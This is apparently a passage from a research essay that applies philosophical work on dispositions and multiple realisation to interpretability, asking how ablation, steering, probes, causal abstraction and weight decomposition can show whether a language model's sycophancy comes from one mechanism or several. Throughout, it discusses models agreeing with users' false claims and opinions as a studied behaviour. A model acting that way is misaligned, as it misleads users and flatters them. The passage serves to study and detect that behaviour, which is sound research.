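Paterson answers that if having two properties together contributes to an effect, each property contributes part of it. If a door opens only for objects that are round and red, a red ball's roundness and redness both help to open it. If the door opens for anything red, the ball's roundness does nothing, and it would be wrong to credit the opening to the ball's being round and red. By the same reasoning, the vial's containing both A and B did not contribute to Jones's death, because A did nothing to him. The vial's poisonousness did contribute, so it cannot be identical to the conjunction of containing A and containing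 B.

This answer is convincing, and it does not depend on the token identity theory. A plays no part in Jones's death, just as the colour of a blue glass plays no part in its breaking. Ingredients form one basis when they work together, but A and B can each work alone.

The defender might say that the basis is the property of containing A or B. Paterson replies that a disjunctive property adds nothing to what A and B already do. In the thesis, Paterson also argues that if "A or B" could kill Jones, there would be no good reason to deny that "A or the water it is dissolved in" could too, and every death would have countless extra causes. Some philosophers defend disjunctive properties, but anyone who accepts them could have identified elasticity with having polymer chains or a metal lattice from the start, without retreating from types to instances. The disjunction also doesn't reduce the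 number of poisons, since a chemist who analysed the mixture would still find two.

### Does the vial have two poisonousnesses?

Another reply is that the vial has two instances of poisonousness, one identical to its containing A and the other to its containing B. Armstrong called this piling, where one object has two instances of the same type at the same time, and most philosophers would rather avoid it.

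Paterson argues that the reply is inconsistent. If the two poisonousnesses are piled, and each is identical to the presence of one chemical, then the presence of A and the presence of B are piled too. But piled instances must be of the same type, and these are of different types.

The argument seems weaker than he thinks. The token identity theory allows one instance to belong to two types, so the presence of A is an instance of both containing A and being poisonous. The presence of A and the presence of B could then be of the same type as poisons but of different types as chemicals, and piling requires only that they share a type. Paterson's better answer, in the thesis, is that we do not count dispositions this way. Nobody says that a glass has two fragilities. We would say that the mixture is poisonous for more than one reason, and that someone whose belief had two bases held the belief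 once. The way we speak is limited evidence about properties, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to count two dispositions.

Whether one trait can rest on several mechanisms does not depend on this dispute. If piling is possible, a model with two mechanisms for sycophancy has two instances of sycophancy, but both are instances of the same trait in the same model.

### Does it have two different dispositions?

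The most serious reply is that the vial has two dispositions of different types, and that "poisonous" is a loose word for both. If A stops the heart and B stops the breathing, one might say that the vial has one disposition to stop hearts and another to stop breathing. Each would then have one basis, so there would be no plural realisation. The reply applies Heil's view of elasticity to a single object. He makes the same point about fragility with a light bulb, an ice cube and a kneecap, which all shatter but in very different ways.

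Paterson holds that manifestations alone distinguish one disposition from another, so flammability differs from elasticity because flammable things burn and elastic things spring back. He also holds that two bases can have the same manifestation but different masks. His example is a vial containing several strains of *E. coli* that all produce the same toxin. One strain survives antibiotics by pumping them out and another by altering the sites where they bind. The strains kill in the same way, so on his view the vial has one deadly disposition, although different drugs would mask it in different strains.

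The bacteria are not an ideal example. If all the strains kill with the same toxin, then arguably they share a basis and differ only in how they protect it. Paterson made the manifestations identical, which also made the bases look alike. The thesis has a better example, in which the two poisons both kill by blocking the same kind of receptor. Two chemicals with different structures can do that, so the bases differ even though they lead to the same final steps. A person could be resistant to one and not the other, perhaps because the body breaks it down before it reaches the receptor.

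That still leaves the premise that manifestations alone distinguish dispositions. Barbara Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* describes what it calls the standard conception, which defines a disposition by its stimulus together with its manifestation, or by several such pairs. Vetter's alternative defines a disposition by its manifestation alone, so fragility is simply the disposition to break, and a fragile vase is one that can break easily.

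Vetter has some good reasons for leaving out the stimulus. Words for dispositions usually name only the manifestation. "Fragile" comes from the Latin for "break", and the Oxford English Dictionary defines it as "liable to break or be broken". The stimuli of fragility also have little in common. A glass may break when a spoon hits it or a soprano sings to it, and an old wooden chair may split when someone moves it to a warmer room. Some dispositions, such as a drainpipe's disposition to leak, seem to have no stimulus. But Vetter claims in the paper only that her conception deserves serious consideration, and leaves open whether it is better than the standard one.

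Defining a disposition by its manifestation alone, without its stimulus, can also count different dispositions as one. A heavy bottle of poison can kill someone who drinks from it or someone it hits on the head. On such a definition, the bottle has a single disposition to kill, with its contents as one basis and its weight as another. That may be acceptable for "deadly", but it is clearly wrong for "poisonous". Sycophancy is closer to "poisonous". A model that endorses a false claim because the user made it is being sycophantic, but a model that endorses the claim because it has learned the same falsehood, and would have asserted it unprompted, is not.

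Even if the stimulus matters, the vial can have one disposition with two bases. If the stimulus is that a human being drinks from the vial, both Jones and Smith meet it. With a narrower stimulus, the vial may seem to have two dispositions, one to kill people who are resistant to A and one to kill people who are resistant to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats "poisonous" as a word for different dispositions depending on whether the speaker has humans, dogs or birds in mind. The standard conception is therefore compatible with plural realisation, provided that the stimulus is fairly general. Paterson could have used this point and relied less on his first premise.

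His actual response is that someone who divides dispositions this finely within one object should divide them just as finely between objects. The elasticity of rubber and that of metal would then be two dispositions, as Heil says, so there would be no distinct realisation and no reason to retreat from types to instances. This works well against Mumford, who accepts distinct realisation, but not against Heil, who can consistently divide dispositions finely everywhere and deny that any disposition has more than one kind of basis.

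Paterson has therefore shown that if the pane and the record share one disposition despite their different structures, a difference in structure is not enough to give the vial two dispositions. Similarly, someone who calls two models sycophantic despite their different mechanisms needs a reason beyond that difference to deny that sycophancy is a single trait in one model with both mechanisms.

### Spare parts and different parts

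Biologists draw a related distinction between redundancy and degeneracy. In Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally's 2001 account, a system is redundant if identical elements perform the same function, and degenerate if structurally different elements do. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article about the immune system, illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two identical engines is redundant, and one with sails and oars is degenerate. Either boat can keep moving if one means of propulsion fails. But a fuel shortage stops both engines, while the boat with sails and oars can still be rowed when there is no wind.

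Redundancy is not plural realisation in Paterson's sense, at least if we describe the bases by their kind. Two drops of the same poison are portions of one chemical, so anyone who is resistant to one drop is resistant to the other. Degeneracy is much closer to plural realisation, because A and B are different chemicals and a person like Jones or Smith can be resistant to one but not the other.

Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, apply the distinction between redundancy and degeneracy to the control of movement. They argue that redundant and degenerate elements have the same effect under one set of conditions, so researchers have to change the conditions to tell them apart. Redundant elements then fail together, while degenerate elements begin to differ in their effects.

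Their clearest example is an experiment that Powell and colleagues published in 2021 on the neurons that control a crab's gastric mill, the part of its stomach that grinds food. The researchers could start the grinding rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide. The two rhythms were comparable, although they involved different neurons and mechanisms. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently, even though it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron. Input from a sensory neuron affected them similarly.

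Paclet and Duprat conclude that the two circuits are degenerate with respect to the hormone and redundant with respect to the sensory input. They compare degeneracy to solubility, which always depends on a solvent. Making the terms relative to a condition suits their purposes, since they define both by the effects of elements and not by their structure. It is less suitable for counting causal bases. The hormone had already revealed a difference between the mechanisms, and the sensory input did not remove it. A difference in behavior under one condition is good evidence that there are two mechanisms, even if they behave alike under another condition, because that condition may not involve what makes them different.

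Whether two mechanisms count as different also depends on how much detail the description includes. Paclet and Duprat discuss a review by Albantakis and colleagues in which four neurons send signals to a fifth. If each signal is strong enough to make the fifth neuron fire, Albantakis and colleagues call the four neurons redundant. If the signals are weaker and of unequal strength, so that only certain combinations make it fire, they call those combinations degenerate. The two cases differ only in the strengths of the connections, so a description of the cell bodies alone would show no difference in structure. In an artificial network these strengths are the weights, so two components with the same design but different weights can still be different mechanisms.

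### The same possibilities in a network

Each of these kinds has a counterpart in neural networks, though the definitions alone cannot settle which of them occur:

- **Distinct realisation:** two separately trained models could both be sycophantic, each through a different mechanism.
- **Variable realisation:** one model could remain sycophantic through a round of fine-tuning that replaced the mechanism behind its agreement.
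- **Partial plural realisation:** several parts of a model's weights could produce agreement only when all of them work together.
- **Whole plural realisation:** one model could contain two different mechanisms, either of which would be enough to make it sycophantic.
- **Disjunctive realisation:** one mechanism could make a model agree with false dates, and another could make it agree with mistaken sums.
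- **Redundancy:** a model could contain two copies of the same mechanism, so that it would stay sycophantic if one copy stopped working.
- **Degeneracy:** two mechanisms with different structures could produce the same agreement on ordinary inputs and different responses on unusual ones.

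## How can two mechanisms be told from one in the same weights?

Suppose a language model agrees with 80% of users' false claims, half of them wrong dates and half mistaken sums. Researchers suspect two parts of its weights, A and B, and find that the model never agrees with a false claim once they ablate both. A and B could still be related in at least four ways, and ablating one at a time helps to separate them:

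| How A and B are related | Nothing ablated | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They work only together | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either is enough alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Their contributions add up | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| A handles dates, B handles sums | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

If A and B work only together, ablating either one ends the agreement. Prior and colleagues would call A and B two ingredients of one basis, even though two ablations with large effects may look like evidence of two mechanisms.

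The last two rows can be told apart only by sorting the claims by topic. If the contributions add together, a model without A agrees with 40% of the wrong dates and 40% of the mistaken sums. If A handles dates, the model agrees with none of the wrong dates but still 80% of the mistaken sums.

In the second row, ablating either A or B alone changes nothing because the other still produces the agreement. Anyone who ran the usual experiment of ablating one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If A and B differ in kind, this is what Paterson calls whole plural realisation, the case illustrated by the vial with two poisons.

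*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the error to the counterfactual theory of causation, which most experiments on networks rely on. In a simple version of that theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If one of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by this definition the breaking depends on neither throw.

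### Finding mechanisms that are each enough

Researchers could look for a second mechanism by ablating combinations of components, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads. Researchers could test all 10,296 pairs of heads, but there are more than 10⁴³ possible groups.

Running the experiment in reverse takes less work. Researchers start from an input on which the behaviour is absent and restore one component at a time to the value it has when the behaviour is present. If A and B are each enough on their own, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so the test detects both. If they work only together, restoring one does nothing, so the test misses a dependence that the original experiment detects.

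Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combined the two tests. They called the connections into a component an AND gate if all of them must be present, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER if their effects sum. Removing connections reveals AND gates and ADDERs, while restoring them reveals OR gates and ADDERs, so using both tests separates all three. They tried this on the smallest GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Removing one connection from an OR gate hardly changed the output. Removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second from an ADDER added a good deal of damage.

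This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers had sorted the connections by how they responded to similar interventions. Their analysis of what the connections do is more informative. The OR gates, in which either connection is enough, almost exclusively joined connections from components with the same role in the task, while the AND gates typically joined connections from components with different roles. Many of the OR pairs are therefore closer to backups within one mechanism than to two separate mechanisms.

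It is unclear how often a network has two complete mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour on their own. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes redundant causes as ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller agrees that redundancy is common, but wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. He thinks the effects of causes in a network usually add up, so an experiment can detect the difference each one makes.

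The result of an ablation can also depend on the method used, which the table does not account for. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model multiple-choice questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant contribution that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that it removed anything about the particular city. A search for the mechanism behind a specific answer would therefore include these neurons if it used zeroing, but not if it used replacement.

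### One steering vector can contain two directions

Steering can also make two mechanisms look like one. Suppose that when the model agrees with a wrong date, its activations shift along a direction *a*, and when it agrees with a mistaken sum, they shift along a direction *b*. Let *a* and *b* have length 1 and be perpendicular, so that moving along one leaves the position along the other unchanged. A researcher collects sycophantic answers, half about dates and half about sums, and subtracts the average activation of honest answers to similar claims. The resulting steering vector is

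$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b, \qquad |d| = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 0.71$$

and its cosine with *a*, a measure of alignment that is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

$$\cos(d, a) = \frac{d \cdot a}{|d|\,|a|} = \frac{0.5}{0.71} \approx 0.71$$

The cosine with *b* is the same. Adding 2*d* to the activations adds exactly *a* + *b*, so agreement rises on both dates and sums. Removing the direction *d* halves the shift along *a* when the claim is about a date and the shift along *b* when it is about a sum, which may weaken both kinds of agreement. The researcher would see one vector that controls all the sycophancy, although the model has two directions that never occur together. With *n* perpendicular directions in equal shares, the cosine of each with the average is 1/√*n*, which is still 0.5 for four directions.

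*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied two kinds of sycophancy. In the factual kind, the model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user pushes back. In the opinion kind, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine of −0.11, so they were almost perpendicular. A single vector built from both kinds of example still reduced both, to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions, before too many answers became unclassifiable. That result alone would not have shown that there were two directions. Applying the two vectors separately, with a strength for each, brought the rates down to 9% and 7%.

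A researcher can avoid the mistake by building a separate vector for each kind of input and comparing the vectors. If the vectors differ, there may still be only one mechanism. The directions *a* and *b* might be two signals that feed the same later component, which produces the agreement in both cases.

### When many circuits are not many mechanisms

Researchers can also count too many mechanisms if they treat every explanation that passes their tests as a separate one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check a very large share of the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The team ran every possible circuit in this network as a network of its own, and 85 circuits computed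 XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings across all circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so the problem may be less severe in them than in these small networks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

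The 85 circuits are not 85 mechanisms, because many of them must overlap. Only three connections lead to the network's output neuron, and every circuit needs at least one of them, so at most three circuits could be completely separate from one another. The experiment shows that the usual test, whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, does not identify a single circuit. This matters to someone who wants to count a network's mechanisms, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

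Even circuits with no parts in common may not be separate mechanisms. Yavuz also tested questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He set 12 neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first step, and the model then tended to give that step's answer, "France" instead of "Paris". He also tried all 4,096 possible groups of these neurons. The full set changed the model's preferred answer on 28 question chains across three models, and in 17 of these, two groups with no shared neuron could each change it alone.

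The neurons' effects came close to adding up, so separate groups that are each enough to produce the behaviour need not be separate mechanisms. If 12 voters have one vote each and any four votes carry a motion, there are 495 groups that could carry it, and three of them can have no members in common, yet all the voters are doing the same thing. Similarly, if a behaviour appears whenever a sum passes a threshold, many separate groups of neurons will be enough to produce it. Yavuz found separate groups more often where the model had been less sure of its original answer, as one would expect if fewer neurons were needed, though he chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the data.

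### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and also from a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they extracted three circuits per model, 75 in all, with a search that deletes connections one after another as long as the output barely changes.

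The circuits for copying rare and common words differed a good deal, but most of the variation came from the search that found them. In the largest model, two circuits for different frequency bands shared on average 36.6% of the connections that appeared in either, while two circuits for the same band shared only 38.5%. The differences therefore don't show that the models copy rare and common words in separate ways.

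To find out whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections that appeared under all five conditions, then added the connections that had appeared for only one band and measured accuracy on every band. If the added connections belonged to a special mechanism for rare words, for example, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band.

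The strict core was not enough by itself, reaching only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. A broader core of connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest, which was already poor at the task. Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, replacing activations from one band with activations from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference.

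One result from the largest model fits less well. Whole circuits for the rarer words reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits for the more common words reached only 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of what the others used. A second task, matching verbs to their subjects, supports this explanation, because the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

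The study is good evidence that these models do not have separate mechanisms for copying rare and common words. It does not show that copying has only one mechanism, because the circuits would transfer just as well if a model had two routes and used both for all words alike. Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with several independent pathways but do not establish that these exist.

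### Double dissociation

A negative result means little if the tests could not have detected two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, using a cue at the start of the prompt to indicate which rule applied. Under one rule, the network had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged the copying but spared the memorised answers, while ablating MLP layers did the reverse.

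The circuit search then gave very different results from those for word frequency. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, and circuits for different rules shared 21%. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are as separate as these. Mechanisms that develop in a large language model may be much less separate.

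The check on the heads and MLP layers is a double dissociation, a form of evidence that Baez and colleagues borrow from cognitive science. Tim Shallice's 1988 account applies it to mental processes that damage can impair independently. If a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, both could still depend on the same process, because the first ability may be more fragile. If a different injury has the opposite effect, fragility cannot explain both cases. In a network, researchers need one intervention that changes one behaviour and leaves another intact, and a second intervention that does the opposite.

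Baez and colleagues tested their two kinds of sycophancy this way. For each kind, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and then tried it on the other kind. A score of 1 means perfect classification and 0.5 means guessing. In Llama, the factual probe scored 0.91 on factual sycophancy and 0.61 on opinion sycophancy, while the opinion probe scored 0.92 on opinion sycophancy and 0.70 on factual sycophancy. In Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, both probes worked well on the other kind, scoring 0.91 and 0.87.

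Steering is a better test than probing, because probes only read activations. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by 19. The factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, while the opinion vector changed it by 11. This is at best a partial dissociation, since each vector also affected the other behaviour. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of conversations may also differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy.

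Even a clean double dissociation shows only that some part of each process is separate. Suppose one component detects that the user cares about a fact, another detects that the user cares about an opinion, and both feed a third that produces agreement. Ablating either detector would remove one kind of sycophancy and leave the other intact, although both kinds depend on the same third component.

The method also needs two behaviours to compare. If A and B are each enough for the same behaviour on all the inputs in a test, ablating either one alone has no effect, so there is nothing to dissociate. Researchers would first have to find conditions in which A and B affect behaviour differently, just as the two poisons affect Jones differently because he is resistant to one of them.

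### Matching a network to a simpler model

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that ablation reveals whether a network uses something, but not how. In causal abstraction, a stricter approach, researchers write down a simple causal model, which is a short algorithm with a few variables, and match each variable to part of the network's activations. They then change a variable in the model and replace the matching activations in the network. If the two interventions always have the same effect on the answer, the model is an abstraction of the network.

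The method can distinguish mechanisms that normally give the same answer if researchers choose the inputs well. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how a model answers "What does Tim love?" after reading "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." It considers three ways to find "tea". The model might track that the question concerns the fourth clause, look up whatever goes with Tim, or carry a direct pointer to the word "tea". All three give the right answer on the original text.

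They therefore paired it with a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Ann love?" They copied the activations from the end of this second input into the model's run on the first. A mechanism that tracks position would select the second clause of the original text and answer "jam". One that looks up the person would find what Ann loves there and answer "ale", and a direct pointer would lead to "pie". Because these answers differ, they show which mechanism the model is using. The model's answers showed a mixture of all three, and the mixture depended on where the clause stood in the list.

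If different mechanisms work on different inputs, no single simple causal model will fit the network on all of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) divides the inputs among several candidate models. For each candidate, it looks for the largest set of inputs on which that candidate predicts the effects of interventions with at least a chosen accuracy. If one causal model fitted a network's sycophancy about dates and another fitted its sycophancy about sums, that would be evidence of disjunctive realisation.

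Telling two mechanisms from one depends on how freely researchers may match variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. An algorithm with one mechanism and an algorithm with two would then fit the same network equally well. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear matches, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions in the activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks do. The restriction is therefore reasonable, but it assumes that the network being studied encodes its variables linearly.

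Méloux and colleagues found that matches can be ambiguous even in a tiny network. In their XOR example, they tested just two algorithms, and both passed the interchange test perfectly. They found 159 ways to place one or the other in the same network. Their matches could leave out some of the network's states, which the full theory of causal abstraction does not permit, so a stricter test might exclude some of the 159. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

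### Dividing up the weights

Weight-space decomposition starts from the weights rather than from a behaviour or a proposed algorithm. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues splits the weights into components, and counting mechanisms then means counting components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the method, says that the components that meet the method's conditions are the network's mechanisms. The count is a matter of fact under that definition, but only because the definition settles what a mechanism is.

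The method assumes that the network's weights are the sum of several sets of numbers, one for each mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) calls this assumption parameter linearity. But components unrelated to the network's real mechanisms could also sum to the right weights and reproduce its outputs. The method's condition on removing idle components is meant to exclude such cases.

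If the components are real, the method should find the same ones each time. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) checked this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, using a version that recovers only the parts of the weights the network uses on chosen inputs. Their inputs were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs from different random starting points gave similar components. They also decomposed the weights for both lines at once and for each line separately. The joint decomposition had 77 components, and 69 of them matched components from the separate ones: 18 from the numpy line only, 19 from the pandas line only, and 32 from both.

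In a larger model, Vigouroux and Sharkey suppressed the two completions by ablating the components specific to them, with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the outputs of two pairs of components, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The method was not optimised for such swaps, so their success is good evidence that the components correspond to something in the network.

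This method, the most direct way to count mechanisms in the weights, can find one mechanism where there are two, as in the second row of the table. If A and B are each enough, a decomposition can use A on every input and treat B as idle, because removing B never changes the output. Using as few components as possible makes this result more likely. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that redundant mechanisms may disappear in this way, and say that nobody has yet solved the problem for decompositions of a whole network either.

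### How much detail to count

Vigouroux and Sharkey also looked for everything a small model uses to predict CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 components. Counting each component as a separate mechanism would be odd, like counting each molecule in a vial of poison as a separate basis for its toxicity. Insisting on exactly one mechanism would also be odd, since some components deal only with indentation and others with numbers before a unit. Likewise, the two lines of Python have one partly shared mechanism or two overlapping ones, depending on how many of the 32 shared components one includes.

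The level of description also affects experimental results. Makou and colleagues tested their strict core by keeping either only the connections that the search had selected or all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one selected connection. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with the second method. The core seems to be nearly the whole mechanism at the level of components, but it leaves out most of what the model needs at the level of connections. Similarly, a researcher who divides inputs among candidate algorithms can use fewer algorithms by accepting lower accuracy.

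The number of mechanisms therefore depends on the level of description, but researchers cannot choose it freely. In the transformers with two rules, the copying circuits had 73 to 91 connections and the circuits for memorised answers had 29 to 47, so a description that lists every connection has dozens of parts. A description of the network as simply answering the prompt has one. At the level of attention heads and MLP layers, the ablations could have damaged both rules equally but did not, so the two mechanisms at that level are a finding about the network.

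The useful level for counting causal bases is one at which parts can fail separately. The vial's two poisons can fail separately, however many molecules they consist of. If two parts of a network always failed together, there would be little reason to count them as two. But researchers can test only some of the conditions under which parts might fail separately, so a finding that a trait has one mechanism is more provisional than a clean double dissociation.

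## Do different networks get the same disposition from different mechanisms?

Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights end up with almost all their weights different. If every difference in weights counted as a difference in causal basis, distinct realisation would be universal among neural networks and hardly worth investigating. Some of these differences plainly don't matter. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes many of the weights but not what the network computes. Philosophers of mind had a similar problem, since no two brains are exactly alike, and they used the example of corkscrews to work out a rule for which differences count.

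### Which differences count

In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro proposed that two things realise a capacity in different ways only if they "differ in causally relevant properties", meaning properties that affect how they contribute to the capacity. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* explains this with his example of corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ in material, but that doesn't affect how they remove a cork. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever and a winged corkscrew has two, so they pull the cork differently and count as two realisations.

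Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), turned this into four conditions. Things of types A and B realise some kind in different ways if:

1. one system of classification puts A and B in the same kind;
2. another system puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that separate them in the second system are among those that put them together in the first;
4. the difference between them is not just the ordinary variation among individuals of one kind.

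Two waiter's corkscrews of different colours fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with being a corkscrew. If one has a slightly longer handle, the pair meets the third condition, because the handle helps to pull the cork, but fails the fourth. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post on the Blog of the APA, the same two philosophers say that an hourglass is not a realisation of a watch because it is not "watch-like" enough. Digital and analogue watches count as two realisations because they keep time by different mechanisms.

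People can accept these conditions and still disagree about how much detail to include in describing a mechanism. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that the waiter's corkscrew and the winged corkscrew share a mechanism, since both use a screw and a pull. As an example of different mechanisms doing the same job, he prefers mousetraps, which can work by a spring or by glue. The same disagreement arises over neural networks.

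Shapiro also posed a dilemma for believers in multiple realisation. If two realisers do not differ in causally relevant properties, they are not different realisations. If they do differ, they are different kinds of thing, so no single kind has both as realisers. The second option resembles John Heil's view that the elasticity of rubber and the elasticity of metal are two properties. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies with an example from vision. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both see illusory light and dark stripes at the edges of a brightness gradient. On the standard explanation, the stripes appear because active cells in the eye suppress their neighbours. The crab's eye does this with a tangle of nerve fibres, and the mammal's with a layered sheet of quite different cells. The two mechanisms therefore produce a shared effect that does not follow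 from the definition of an eye as an organ for seeing.

Weiskopf's reply suggests checking whether networks with the same trait share features that the trait's definition doesn't guarantee. For example, two models might be sycophantic through different mechanisms, but both give in more readily when the user sounds confident. That similarity would be a reason to treat their sycophancy as one trait. If the models shared only a tendency to agree with false claims, Shapiro's dilemma would be harder to answer.

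### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have compared mechanisms most closely in networks that learn modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two procedures that small transformers seemed to use for this task. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. With twelve numbers, neighbours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

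The clock procedure adds the angles, so 300° + 90° gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A network can do this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which the attention mechanism makes possible.

The pizza procedure averages the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.50,\,-0.87) + (0,\,1)\big] \approx (0.25,\,0.07)$$

This midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction 15° from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies on the opposite side of the centre at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is the same as 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices like a pizza. This procedure needs only something like an absolute value, which an MLP layer can easily compute.

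Each procedure gives a score to every candidate answer *c*, and the network picks the highest. For inputs *a* and *b*, with *w* the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 10 + 3, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1, but the pizza gives it only 0.26, because 10 and 3 are far apart on the circle. The pizza fails completely when two numbers are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle, whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

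If both procedures occur, they satisfy the corkscrew criterion. They get the same sum by different operations, and they find different sums difficult.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention they had fixed so that it treated both numbers alike. In the fixed network, the score of the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. The score depended much less on that distance in the ordinary network. After the researchers reduced the fixed network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula explained 75%.

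The fixed network used several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. This helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. The circles are closer to redundancy than to plural realisation because they all carry out the same procedure, although they have different weak spots.

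### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

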